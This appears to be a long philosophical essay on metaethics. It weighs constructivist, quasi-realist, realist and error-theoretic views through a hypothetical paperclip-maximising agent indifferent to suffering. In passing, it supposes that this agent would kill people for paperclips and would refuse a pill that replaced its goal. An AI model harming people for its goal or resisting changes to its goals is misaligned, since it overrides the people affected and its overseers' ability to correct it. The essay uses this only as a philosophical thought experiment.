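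The philosopher R. M. Hare dismissed the question of whether values are objective because people's concerns could be the same either way. Mackie compared this to dismissing the question of whether material objects exist because we could have the same experiences in a world containing only minds and their ideas. Mackie is right that a difference can be real even if it leaves our experiences unchanged. But we believe in tables partly because they explain why we keep bumping into them, and one of the main disputes between realists and their critics is whether the authority of values explains anything.

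Assuming that some ranking has unexplained authority also doesn't show which ranking has it. A realist who thinks the authority belongs to a ranking on which suffering matters more than paperclips has to base that view on something about suffering.

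## Accounts that build objectivity out of attitudes

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether the things are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* raises a similar question about value. Do we value things because they are valuable, or are they valuable because we value them? Realists give the first answer and constructivists give the second. But constructivists don't think every answer about what is valuable is as good as any other, just as a chess player can be wrong about the best move even though people invented the game.

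If value comes from valuing, nobody has to explain how we detect values that exist apart from valuing, or why such values should have authority over us. Value's authority would come from our own commitments. But the paperclip agent doesn't seem to have any commitment from which a concern about suffering could follow.

Some constructivists avoid this difficulty by limiting what their theories cover. John Rawls held that the principles of justice are the ones people would agree to if they didn't know who they were going to be. But he assumed that these people were free and equal citizens looking for fair terms of cooperation, so his theory doesn't apply to an agent with no interest in fairness. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a constructivist about *all* reasons can't start from any particular value. She has to start from formal conditions, such as consistency, and see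 what follows.

### Ideal observers and fully rational agents

Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory is an older attempt to get correct answers from attitudes. The observer knows every non-moral fact, vividly imagines everyone's experiences, is impartial and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. In this theory, good things are those the observer would approve of.

Most of us would recoil from Carnival if we vividly imagined the agony in it. But a paperclip agent could model that agony in full detail and remain unmoved, so imagination alone isn't enough to make an observer disapprove. Firth gets the result we expect because his observer is otherwise normal, and normal people mind agony. The paperclip agent could agree about what a normal human would approve of and still ask why that should settle what is good.

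We could require the observer to be compassionate instead. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for any such requirement. If we describe the observer in evaluative terms, we still need an account of those terms. If we don't, we can't guarantee that the observer will approve of the right things. Compassion can be described as a psychological trait, but then we need a reason to choose a compassionate observer over one with a passion for paperclips.

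Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), relied on rationality instead of a special observer. He held that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Being fully rational involves having all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires. He also thought that reasons are the same for everyone in the same circumstances. Together, these claims require that all agents, whatever they want now, would converge on wanting the same things done in the same circumstances if they were fully rational. Smith accepted that if they wouldn't converge, there are no such reasons. He was somewhat encouraged that moral argument often brings people to agree.

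The paperclip agent already knows all the facts, so it could change its desires only by making them more coherent. Smith thinks we do this by finding general desires that explain and justify our specific ones. Someone who wants to help the children on her street and the children in the next town might come to want to help children everywhere. But the paperclip agent has nothing left to unify, because its desire for each paperclip already falls under its desire for as many as possible, which makes it more coherent than any human being. The pleasure agent and the suffering agent are equally coherent, so we have no reason to expect even these two to converge.

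Smith could say that an agent who is indifferent to suffering isn't fully rational, however coherent and well informed. This would save the convergence premise, but only by making a response to the badness of suffering part of rationality. Convergence would then result from that badness, so it couldn't explain it. The success of moral argument among humans doesn't support the premise much either, because humans begin with similar psychologies.

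In later work, Smith tried to derive reasons "from abstract premises about the nature of action and agency", a phrase the philosopher David Enoch quotes in *Constitutivism*. Smith argued that an ideal agent would want to help agents have and exercise rational capacities, and not to interfere with them. The paperclip agent would protect its own reasoning, because it would make fewer paperclips if it reasoned badly. It is harder to see why it would protect anyone else's reasoning, except when this was useful.

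### Korsgaard's argument

Christine Korsgaard has a better-known argument of this kind. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that anyone who values anything must value rational agency, in other people as well as in herself. If she is right, this is true even of someone who begins with the attitudes of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. In outline, her argument is:

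1. A reflective agent can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act.
2. She answers by relying on some description under which she values herself, such as "mother" or "scientist". Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
3. She could give up any particular identity of this kind, but without any she would have no reasons to act at all.
4. She therefore needs practical identities because she is a creature that acts for reasons. Korsgaard calls being such a creature our "humanity".
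5. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must value her own humanity.
6. Reasons are essentially shareable, so if she values her own humanity, she must value everyone's.

A reflective paperclip agent that thinks of itself as a maker of paperclips could accept the first four steps but not the fifth. It must be able to act for reasons in order to value paperclips, but it needn't value that ability for its own sake, just as a climber who needs oxygen to enjoy the view from the summit needn't value oxygen for its own sake. Korsgaard would reply that humanity is more than a precondition, because things get their value from our valuing them. Even so, the source of a status doesn't need to have that status itself, as when a judge who can't sing awards a prize for singing.

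The sixth step is also doubtful. Korsgaard compares reasons to language, which Ludwig Wittgenstein argued could not be private to one speaker. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you recognise that he is giving you a reason. But a chess player can recognise her opponent's reasons for attacking her queen without acquiring any reason to help. The paperclip agent could understand the stranger in the same way.

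If the argument succeeded, it would show that it is wrong for the paperclip agent to turn people into paperclips, but not whether Carnival is better than Garden. It also wouldn't directly cover Garden's animals, which may not be rational agents, although Korsgaard has argued separately that we have obligations to animals.

Korsgaard later put more weight on what action requires. As Leffler (2019) summarises this version in *New Shmagency Worries*, we have to unify ourselves to act at all, and we do this by acting on principles that we can will for everyone. Otherwise we are "mere heaps" of impulses. But the paperclip agent doesn't look like a heap. It has one overriding goal, and it could will that everybody pursue that goal, even if it had to be melted down itself to increase the number of paperclips.

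### "Why should I be an agent?"

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raised an objection that applies even if Korsgaard is right about what agency involves. He imagined a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever feature of agency the norms are meant to come from. When told that it can't really act without this feature, the shmagent asks why it should act, since it is "perfectly happy performing shmactions". Similarly, somebody who moves a knight diagonally isn't playing chess, but that gives him no reason to move it differently unless he has a reason to play chess.

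Ferrero (2009) replies in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that agency is unlike chess in two ways. First, agency is involved in every other activity, since anyone who plays chess, leaves a game of chess or invents a rival game is exercising agency. Second, we can stop playing chess while we think about whether it is worthwhile, but we can't suspend our agency while we think about whether to be agents. Even a person deliberating about suicide is weighing reasons. So a shmagent couldn't ask for a reason to be an agent without already exercising agency.

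Leffler reports that Enoch answered that "You inescapably do this" doesn't imply "You should do this". Enoch added that the shmagent is a way of presenting a problem in our own theory, so it doesn't matter whether such a creature would contradict itself by speaking. Leffler thinks the first answer misses Ferrero's point, because Ferrero uses inescapability to block the shmagent's question and leaves it to other parts of the theory to explain why agency gives us reasons.

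Perhaps the question doesn't need an answer. Paakkunainen's *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems right, since a man may have had no reason to become a father and still have duties to his children.

But none of this shows that the agency we can't escape includes any concern for other people. Evan Tiffany argued that this agency is too thin to support strong norms. Leffler objects that Tiffany assumes, against Korsgaard, that a thinner kind of agency exists, but he reaches a similar conclusion himself. He grants Korsgaard her definition of agency and imagines Martians whose behaviour comes only from beliefs and desires. They don't act on principles they will for everyone, so by her definition they aren't agents. Yet they are intelligent, weigh considerations,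 seem to have reasons for what they do, and can ask whether they should become agents.

The paperclip agent could easily be one of these Martians. If agency requires only planning and responding to reasons as one sees them, the paperclip agent is an agent and has no evident commitment to anybody else. If agency requires more, it may be a shmagent. It would still kill us, and Korsgaard couldn't use its agency to show that it has a reason to spare us.

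### Value from within a standpoint

Sharon Street gives up the claim that all agents would converge on the same values. According to her Humean constructivism, an agent's reasons are whatever follows from the non-evaluative facts and her own evaluative standpoint, which consists of all her judgements about reasons.

This still allows for mistakes. Hopster imagines Laura, who thinks she has a reason to order bluefin tuna. She doesn't know that the species is endangered, but she cares about endangered species and about getting such facts right, so she is already mistaken by her own standards. She could also know the fact but fail to connect it with her order. Her friend Louis can then correct her by showing her what her own values imply.

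The paperclip agent could also make mistakes of this kind, such as melting down a steelworks for the metal when running it would have yielded more paperclips. But on Street's view, its ultimate concern is not mistaken, and it has no reason to prevent suffering except when doing so helps production. She accepts this implication for coherent eccentrics generally. Each of the three agents has a correct ranking of the worlds, and none of these rankings is privileged.

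For actual people, the view is less permissive than it sounds, because most of us have many values that can correct one another. Hopster suggests that even the real Caligula was probably mistaken by the standard of his own values, since he showed little sign of being reflective or well informed. But this is a guess about someone who lived two thousand years ago, and it would be uncomfortable if the case against torture depended on it.

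The theory also has trouble with people who change deeply. Suppose a former member of the Ku Klux Klan comes to think he was wrong about what he had reason to do. Hopster says the man's old values may have contained a reason against racism that he overlooked. If even ideal reflection on those values would have revealed no such reason, Hopster thinks the reformed man is confused to criticise his former self for failing to find one. But the man may be criticising his old values rather than his reasoning. Under Street's theory, he can despise those values but cannot say that they made him wrong about his reasons.

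### Judgements that hold from every standpoint

Hopster tries to recover objectivity through standpoint-invariance. A fully objective judgement would be one that followed from every agent's standpoint.

Our three agents disagree about how to rank every pair of worlds. The same problem arises for any two outcomes, A and B, because there could be a coherent agent whose only final concern is to bring about B instead of A. "A is better than B" doesn't follow from that agent's standpoint. So no ranking of one outcome above another holds from every possible standpoint.

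The claims that may survive are about the structure of valuing, such as that "better than" is transitive, or that an agent has some reason to take effective means to what it values for its own sake. All three of our agents could accept these claims, but they don't determine whether suffering matters more than paperclips.

Hopster concedes that a supposedly objective moral truth might not follow from every coherent agent's standpoint. He suggests that we shouldn't regard the most extreme exceptions as moral agents. But if we exclude the paperclip agent because it doesn't care about suffering, it is no surprise that the remaining agents do. The paperclip agent could likewise exclude everyone indifferent to paperclips and find unanimous support for Factory.

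Hopster also thinks objectivity comes in degrees, and that a judgement is more objective when it follows from more diverse standpoints. Humans share an evolutionary history and many basic needs, so almost everyone has a reason not to put a hand in a fire. "Suffering matters more than paperclips" would presumably score very highly among actual people, but its score is less clear once we include other minds. If only actual standpoints count, engineers could make the badness of suffering less objective by switching on a paperclip agent. If possible standpoints also count, we would need a way to measure what share of an endless variety of minds agrees with us.

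### Blackburn's quasi-realism

Simon Blackburn is a noncognitivist, so he explains what we are doing when we *judge* that suffering is bad, and leaves the question of what makes it bad to ethics. He doesn't think it is bad because we mind it. "Suffering is bad" expresses an attitude but is about suffering, just as "snow is white" expresses a belief but is about snow.

Blackburn therefore treats "Suffering would be bad even if I did not mind it" as a moral claim. According to Salinger's *Expressivism and moral independence* (2023), Blackburn takes such claims to express, roughly, a refusal to make one's disapproval depend on one's own sensibility. The speaker thinks badly of people who would stop opposing cruelty if cruelty stopped upsetting them. A quasi-realist can then say that suffering matters more than paperclips for every agent, and that the paperclip agent is wrong.

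Warenski discusses Nick Zangwill's objection that the independence of morality from our judgements seems to be part of the concept of morality, not a moral commitment. People can coherently reject a moral commitment, but someone who believed that an act became wrong simply because she judged it wrong would have misunderstood what moral judgement is. Neil Sinclair replies that the purpose of moral judgement is to coordinate people's attitudes. Telling you that I disapprove of kicking dogs gives you no reason to disapprove too, but telling you that it hurts them might. Anyone who wants to take part in moral discussion therefore has to appeal to facts about the act, such as the pain it causes, rather than to their own disapproval.

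Warenski finds this convincing but incomplete. The dogs' pain counts against kicking them only if we accept a principle against causing needless pain, and we can ask what makes that principle correct. If correct principles are the ones that would survive reflection by the agent's own standards, then the principles of a man who gradually becomes indifferent to animals and regards this as progress would wrongly count as correct. So would the paperclip agent's. If correct principles are the ones that help people coordinate, their correctness no longer depends only on the agent's attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with Blackburn's account of moral judgement. People might also coordinate with a paperclip agent by agreeing on a share of the world's steel, without agreeing that pain is bad.

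Blackburn can reply that "Which principles are correct?" is itself a moral question, and answer it by saying that the principle against needless pain is correct and the man's indifference is a moral failing. This reply is consistent, but the paperclip agent could defend its own principle in the same way, and on Blackburn's account there is no further fact that only one side gets right.

Blackburn explains the thought "I might be wrong" as the thought that I might change my mind if I became better informed or more sensitive. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that, on this account, I can suspect other people of errors that no such improvement would correct, but I can never suspect myself of them.

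### Dworkin on objectivity

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin extended the idea that claims of objectivity are moral claims. In his view, calling abortion *objectively* wrong means that it would be wrong even if nobody thought so, and we have to defend this with moral arguments. He mocked the alternative view that special moral particles, which he called "morons", make moral claims true.

In the case of the three agents, Dworkin's view implies that we should defend the objective importance of suffering by pointing out what agony is like for the person who feels it, and that a paperclip feels nothing. The paperclip agent's indifference isn't a counterargument. A privileged ranking exists if the best moral arguments support one. Physics can't refute this view, but it is open to the same complaint as Yudkowsky's. An agent that reasoned only about clippyflurph could also insist that every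 challenge to its standards be settled by those standards. To rule out this defense, Dworkin needs a reason to think that our moral arguments answer a question the paperclip agent also faces.

Dworkin also thought that Mackie's denial of objective values was itself a moral position, because denying that anything is wrong takes a side on moral questions. An error theorist can reply that she isn't calling cruelty permissible, since she rejects claims that anything is permissible as well.

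Dworkin posed a dilemma for Blackburn's quasi-realism. If quasi-realists can't make sense of everything we ordinarily say about morality, their theory fails, and if they can, nothing distinguishes them from realists. Salinger reports a reply that Michael Smith made on the quasi-realists' behalf. Quasi-realists and realists may say all the same things about suffering, but they disagree about what moral beliefs are, which is a question of psychology and metaphysics. Quasi-realists think we can fully explain what it is to judge that suffering is bad without mentioning badness, and realists think we can't.

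Salinger argues that Smith's reply doesn't rule out a different objection, because a claim can matter to ethics without being an ethical claim. "Arsenic is poisonous" is a claim of chemistry, but it helps explain why we shouldn't put arsenic in someone's food. Enoch has argued that people whose tastes conflict ought to compromise, whereas people who disagree about morality may sometimes refuse to. If he is right, and if a moral disagreement turned out to be only a clash of preferences, the suffering agent might have to compromise with the paperclip agent. Mackie's claim that the two orders of question are completely independent would then be too strong, even if Dworkin is wrong that they are all questions within ethics.

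## Arguments that some reasons hold whatever an agent wants

In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning could lead her from motives she already has to doing it. He called such reasons internal. An external reason would apply to someone even if nothing she cared about could lead her to act on it, and Williams doubted that any exist.

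Internal reasons can still differ from what someone feels like doing. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and has in front of him a bottle of petrol that he takes for gin. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because he wants to only on account of a mistake. Williams also had a generous idea of motives, which for him included loyalties, projects and emotional tendencies, and he let imagination count as part of reasoning. His argument goes roughly like this:

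1. If something is a reason for someone to act, she must be able to act for that reason, and it would then explain what she did.
2. Only something that motivates her can explain it.
3. To act on an external reason, she would therefore need a new motive, and she would have to acquire it by reasoning correctly.
4. But reasoning about what to do has to start from motives she already has.
5. So she could never reach an external reason by reasoning, and we have no grounds for saying that she has one.

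John McDowell replied that someone might come to see a reason through upbringing or something like a conversion. For example, a person who hears only noise in a string quartet may learn to hear more after years of listening, and what they learn to hear may have been there all along.

If Williams is right, the paperclip agent has no reason to prevent anyone's agony except when that helps production. We could still call it ruthless, but we couldn't add that it has a reason to stop. Factory might even be worse than Garden whatever the agent wants. But if that gave the agent no reason to do anything, the ranking would be correct for it in only a thin sense. Defenders of a privileged ranking have therefore tried to show that some reasons are external. (Whether an agent who recognised such a reason would have to be moved by it is a further question.)

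### Nagel and the burns ward

Thomas Nagel thinks that a person's pain gives everyone a reason to want it relieved, whatever else they want. In his 1979 lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, he imagined a patient with severe burns. The patient understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his neighbour's pain gives the neighbour one. But he asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller, a question Nagel calls crazy.

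His argument for this verdict, which he developed in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), has six steps:

1. A person in pain wants it to stop. She doesn't choose to want this, and the wish doesn't rest on some earlier desire.
2. Her pain gives her a reason to get rid of it.
3. She can also consider the pain from outside, as something happening to one person among many. From there, she has no grounds for overruling the reaction of the person who feels it.
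4. That reaction is to the pain itself. In its most basic form, it doesn't include the thought that the pain is *hers*.
5. So what she endorses from outside is that the pain ought not to go on, whoever is having it.
6. Everyone therefore has a reason to want it to stop.

Williams could accept the second step, because the sufferer already has a motive to end the pain. By the sixth step, the reason belongs to everybody. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if a full statement of it has to refer back to the person who has it, as in "everyone has a reason to end their own pain". "Everyone has a reason to end pain" states an agent-neutral reason, because it makes no such reference. Nagel has to get from the agent-relative principle to the agent-neutral one.

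Hookom, in *But What Kind of Badness?*, objects to Nagel's starting point, which he thinks relies on an implausible account of what pain is like. A grieving widow, for example, may be in pain and not want to be rid of it. Hookom finds it more plausible that pain is bad only if somebody wants it to stop. The objection is less convincing for burns, which hardly anyone wants to go on feeling, and Nagel could restrict his argument to pains like those.

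The disputed move from "bad for me" to "bad" comes at the fourth and fifth steps. A woman who looks out of her front door and thinks "it's raining" needn't think about where she is, but her thought is only about the weather there, so it doesn't follow that it is raining everywhere. Similarly, a patient may think "this is awful" without thinking about herself, even if the pain is awful only for her. Carlson (1990) makes a related objection in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*. He argues that even if everyone's pain is equally awful, we would need a further reason to conclude that this awfulness is agent-neutral, and he says Nagel doesn't provide one.

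A defender of Nagel could argue that if the patient accepts only agent-relative reasons, he has to say that he has a reason to want a painkiller, but that nobody else on the ward has any reason to want him to get one. Few people could believe this while in agony and calling for a nurse. That is some evidence for Nagel's conclusion, but humans already sympathize with one another, which may be why the burned man's question sounds crazy. If the paperclip agent asked how the neighbour's pain concerned it, we would find the question chilling but not confused.

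Korsgaard thinks that the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral values is the wrong way to account for such cases. She holds that values are "intersubjective", rather than subjective or objective, and depend on relations between people. The neighbour's groans would then give the patient a reason because of the relation between the two of them. This fits the burns ward, but it is unclear whether the paperclip agent has such a relation to anybody.

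In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel later explained that the values he believes in are truths, such as the truth that we have a reason not to do something if it would make another creature suffer, rather than extra properties of goodness and badness. He thinks we can recognise these truths by generalising from our own suffering. This makes values less mysterious, but Carlson disputes the generalisation. An unfeeling paperclip agent would also have no suffering to generalise from. It might still have a reason to prevent pain, but it couldn't discover that reason this way.

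### Tuesdays and future agony

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays, to show that a preference can be irrational even if it rests on no mistake. The man knows that agony on Tuesday will hurt as much as agony on Wednesday, and that he will be the one who feels it. He prefers the Tuesday agony only because of the day, which Parfit thinks is no reason at all.

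A later argument, from Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), leaves out the calendar. Parfit gives the name "subjectivism" to the view that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires. He then imagines someone who doesn't care about future agony. As T. R. Edward sets it out, the argument is:

- This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
- Subjectivism entails that he has no such reason.
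- So subjectivism is false.

One objection is that everybody wants to avoid future agony. Parfit replied that many people who believed in Hell tried to stop sinning only when they became ill and Hell seemed near. (They may have cared all along and been weak-willed, but the argument needs only a possible person.)

Other desire-based theories can avoid the second premise. Huemer (2013), in *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism*, notes that such theories may appeal to the desires someone will have later, or would have after reflection. The indifferent man will presumably want the agony to stop once it starts. A theory that counts his later desires therefore gives him a reason to avoid it now, though that reason would still depend on what he wants.

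Against these theories, Parfit would have to insist that the man has a reason to avoid agony whatever he wants, now or later. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, Parfit thought that we can see this just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. The comparison is imperfect because we can check a sum by counting apples, whereas the two sides disagree about whether ending up in agony shows that someone was mistaken to ignore it.

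### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street, the Humean constructivist, answered Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) by asking in detail what a man with this indifference would be like. According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers two versions of him.

In the first case, he is indifferent to what happens on a Tuesday only while that Tuesday is still to come. On Monday, he happily books an operation without anaesthetic for the next day. At midnight his preferences change, and he is desperate to cancel it. His Monday self has to prevent this, perhaps by hiding the telephone, and his Tuesday self tries to get around whatever his Monday self has done. It is almost as though another agent took over his body once a week, so what has gone wrong looks more like one agent mistreating another than like a single coherent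 agent with an irrational preference.

In the second version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain before, during and after it. She supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history has made him feel detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the heat of burning coals. He still has the sensation, but he stays calm and doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it seems quite sensible for him to book his dentist for a Tuesday.

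Street calls agents like this ideally coherent eccentrics. They have bizarre values but are fully consistent and well informed. We readily call them irrational when we imagine an ordinary person with one strange preference, who will be in agony when Tuesday comes. When we imagine an agent whose whole psychology fits the preference, it is no longer obvious that he is making a mistake, but Street's opponent has to say that he could be.

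The author of *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies for the realist that Street has changed the example. Indy's experience on Tuesdays is different from his experience on other days, so his preference may be tracking how much he suffers and have nothing to do with the calendar. If he were locked in a dungeon, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. Parfit's man should instead have the same psychology all week and care about Tuesdays as such. We can then offer him a choice:

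- On Tuesday, a machine will give him the full experience of intense suffering, after making him believe that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from it.
- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

Anyone who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays picks the first option. If Indy picks the second, he wasn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks the first, he is as irrational as Parfit's man, according to the post.

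This shows that Indy seems reasonable partly because he doesn't really suffer. It doesn't show that someone who picks the first option is mistaken, and the post relies on intuition for that claim. Street could say that such a person is a very alien creature, who knows exactly what the machine will do to him and stands by his choice whenever he isn't deceived about the date. We find it hard to believe he chose well when we imagine him screaming in the machine, but Street can explain this reaction to his agony by what we value.

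### Which fault could the paperclip agent have?

Critics could accuse the paperclip agent of one of three faults, or they could conclude that it has none:

- It might have a false belief. But it knows how many creatures will suffer and how badly. The only fact it could be missing is one about reasons or value, and a critic who mentions such a fact is assuming that realism is true.
- It might be incoherent, like the man whose Monday and Tuesday selves are at war. But it has one goal, and it would refuse a pill that replaced that goal.
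- It might fail to respond to a reason, namely the reason that agony gives every agent to prevent it. This is the charge that Nagel and Parfit would make, and Williams would reject it.
- It might have no fault, and simply care about something else. This is Street's verdict. It is compatible with fighting the agent, since we have reasons of our own to stop it.

The case of the Tuesday man helps the realist less here than it might seem to. His preference seems irrational because he cares about pain but makes an exception for Tuesdays that he can't justify. The paperclip agent is equally indifferent to pain on every day of the week, so we can't object to its preferences as arbitrary in the same way.

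Parfit's agony argument comes closer, because the person in it doesn't care about future agony on any day. But the argument concerns only his own agony. We would need another argument, such as Nagel's, or a separate appeal to what seems self-evident, to establish a reason to prevent other people's agony.

### Enoch's two arguments

David Enoch, who invented the shmagent, is a realist himself, and *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) contains two arguments that don't depend on imagining strange agents. The first starts from how we should treat people we disagree with. Suppose that two friends have one free afternoon, and one wants to play tennis while the other wants to see a film. Neither should insist on getting their way, and they might toss a coin. Now suppose that they have to cut either the red or the blue wire on a bomb. The friend with good evidence for red shouldn't agree to toss a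 coin just because the other says blue. If the disagreement is over whether they may set fire to a cat for fun, the friend who objects can stand her ground here too. In outline:

- If moral judgements only reported or expressed preferences, moral disagreements would be clashes of preferences.
- When mere preferences clash, people ought to look for an impartial compromise.
- In moral disagreements, they often shouldn't.
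- So moral judgements don't only report or express preferences.

The second premise is too general. The friends should compromise over tennis because only their own afternoon is at stake, whereas in the other case a cat would suffer. A noncognitivist can say that the cat's pain makes compromise wrong without claiming any special status for her own attitude. Even if both friends came to believe that their disagreement about the cat was only a clash of preferences, it would be odd to conclude that they should compromise by singeing its tail. So the contrast Enoch noticed may come from what the judgements are about rather than from whether they describe attitude-independent facts.

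In his second argument, Enoch claims that we should believe in attitude-independent reasons because we can't deliberate without them, much as many philosophers think we should believe in electrons because we can't explain what we observe without them. A student choosing between law and philosophy is trying to find out which choice makes more sense, unlike a shopper who grabs one of several identical tins. She therefore has to suppose that something other than her own decision favours one of them. A list of her desires won't be enough, because she can ask which of them are worth acting on. And she can't give up deliberating, just as she can't give up trying to understand the world.

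The main objection is that the student needs less than Enoch thinks. She needs only an answer that her decision doesn't create, so that she can get it wrong, and Street's theory provides one. People can be wrong about what follows from their own values, as the student would be if she chose law without realising how much she would hate arguing in court. Enoch could reply that finding out what one values feels different from finding out what to do. Even if he is right, being unable to deliberate without an assumption doesn't make the assumption true, just as a general who can't lead his troops without believing that they will win may still lose.

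In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) points out that conclusions about what is good or what we should do, unlike scientific ones, ideally lead to action. He has argued elsewhere that the normative facts leave open what to do. If so, knowing them wouldn't complete the student's deliberation either.

The paperclip agent seems to choose between plans by estimating how many paperclips each would produce, without beliefs about reasons. If this counts as deliberation, deliberation doesn't require such beliefs. If it isn't deliberation, Enoch's argument may support our belief in reasons, but it gives the agent no grounds for sharing that belief.

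### Huemer's proof

Huemer tries to prove moral realism from the mere possibility that it is true. His argument concerns "first person" reasons, which depend on a person's evidence. In his version of the petrol case, Thurston is thirsty and justifiably believes that his glass contains water, but it contains petrol. He has a first person reason to drink it. The petrol gives him a "third person" reason not to, whether or not he can know about it.

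The proof depends on Huemer's Probabilistic Reasons Principle. Roughly, if knowing something would give you a reason to act, then having some evidence for it also gives you a reason, though perhaps a weak one. Jack, for example, likes firing his gun in random directions in the woods. If he knew that a bullet would hit somebody, he would have a reason not to fire, so he has some reason not to fire if there is any chance of it. The risk of a meteor strike, by contrast, gives you no reason to move, because a meteor is just as likely to land on the next spot. To handle such cases, Huemer applies the principle only if knowing that the claim was *false* would give you no reason against acting.

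He applies the principle to torturing babies for fun:

1. The Probabilistic Reasons Principle is true.
2. If we knew that torturing babies was objectively wrong, we would have a reason to avoid it.
3. If we knew that it wasn't objectively wrong, this would give us no reason to do it.
4. We have some reason to believe that it is objectively wrong, because moral realism might be true, and if it is, torturing babies is surely one of the things that are wrong.
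5. So we have a reason to avoid torturing babies.

Hardly anyone would deny the conclusion. Huemer's next step is the controversial one. He argues that none of the premises depends on what the agent wants or on how observers feel about torturing babies, so the conclusion, which follows from them, doesn't either. He concludes that we have a moral reason that holds whatever we want and whatever anyone thinks of torture, which is all he means by moral realism.

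The objection Huemer takes most seriously is that the principle may fail when we are unsure about the theory of reasons itself. If all reasons depend on desires, the possibility that an act is objectively wrong gives a reason to avoid it only to someone who wants to do what she has reason to do. Huemer replies with another example, in which God shows you a blue button and tells you that you have most reason to press it, for reasons you don't currently recognise and he won't reveal. Huemer thinks pressing it would be rational, and concludes that being rational includes wanting to do what one has most reason to do.

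But somebody who agrees with Williams could press the button too, because people often fail to see what their own motives give them reason to do. The paperclip agent would press it if it thought God meant that doing so would produce more paperclips. If God added that it wouldn't, the agent would not press the button, and we would again have to ask whether that is a fault.

Huemer admits that his proof doesn't establish any objective third-person reasons, and that the reason it does establish may be very weak. He also allows that a sadist's desires could give her a reason to torture. So even if the proof works, a paperclip agent that thought moral realism very unlikely might have only a weak objective reason to spare a baby, and a stronger reason to make paperclips.

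Francén (2024), in *A Failed Proof of Moral Realism*, is willing to grant Huemer's argument against torture but objects to the claim that its conclusion holds independently of attitudes, because Huemer conflates the agent's attitudes with those of observers. A cultural relativist can say that our society's standards forbid torture no matter what the torturer wants. The torturer's reason would then depend on our attitudes but not on his own desires, so independence from the agent's desires doesn't establish realism.

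Huemer also notes that the Probabilistic Reasons Principle wouldn't become false if we started to approve of torturing babies. Francén replies that the principle is about what people have reason to do when something might be the case, so the relevant attitudes are our attitudes to people who act on such chances, not our attitude to torturing babies. A relativist will say that the principle is true by our standards, and a noncognitivist will say that to accept it is to approve of acting in this way. Huemer assumes what he set out to prove when he treats the principle as true whatever anyone's attitudes are.

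Huemer anticipated a similar objection. The principle covers evidence and self-interest as well as morality, so he thought that denying its objective truth would mean giving up all objective reasons. Francén answers that someone could accept the principle as objectively true for reasons for belief but not for moral reasons. Many critics of moral realism also argue against objective reasons in general, and the proof would have to assume that they are wrong.

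Huemer also argues that our reason to avoid torturing babies is that it might be objectively wrong. Since this doesn't appeal to anyone's desires or attitudes, he concludes that it must be an objective moral reason. Francén compares it with the fact that punching someone in the face will cause suffering. Relativists and noncognitivists can agree that this objective fact is a reason not to punch people, but they deny that its *being* a reason is a further fact that holds whatever anyone's attitudes are. Likewise, the paperclip agent can know that its furnace will cause agony, and even that using it might be objectively wrong, but it doesn't follow that either fact gives the agent a reason independent of everyone's attitudes.

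## Arguments that no ranking is independent of attitudes

If Francén's objections to Huemer succeed, they leave moral realism unproved but not refuted. Mackie had two main arguments that objective values don't exist. One, which he called the argument from relativity, is based on moral disagreement. The other is based on how strange objective values would have to be.

### Disagreement

Disagreement alone proves little, since people also disagree about history and medicine. Mackie's argument concerns what best explains it. Some societies approve of monogamy and others don't. Perhaps there is an objective fact about whether monogamy is good, and whole societies have failed to see it. Or perhaps people approve of monogamy because they grew up with it. In a passage that Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity* quotes, Mackie says that differences between moral codes are "more readily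 explained by the hypothesis that they reflect ways of life". MIT OpenCourseWare puts the argument roughly like this:

1. People disagree a great deal about morality.
2. The best explanation is that there are no objective moral facts.
3. So we have good reason to believe that there are none.

To support the second premise, Mackie has to show that moral disagreement differs from disagreement about facts. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) makes the contrast, admittedly crudely, by saying that all cultures agree on physics and mathematics but still disagree about ethics. Scientists disagree too, but Mackie thought this was because their evidence is thin. Disagreement about monogamy and polygamy is hard to explain that way.

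A realist can reply that societies share basic principles but apply them in different circumstances. In a village with a single well, people may condemn anyone who waters a garden, while in a rainy village nobody minds. Both villages could accept that nobody should use up what others need to live. Mackie anticipated this reply and answered that it would make only the most general principles objective, and that people often judge an act wrong because of how it strikes them, not because they have derived its wrongness from a principle.

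The reply doesn't work for the pleasure agent and the suffering agent. They agree about everything that Carnival and Garden contain, so they must disagree about the principle itself, rather than applying the same principle to different facts.

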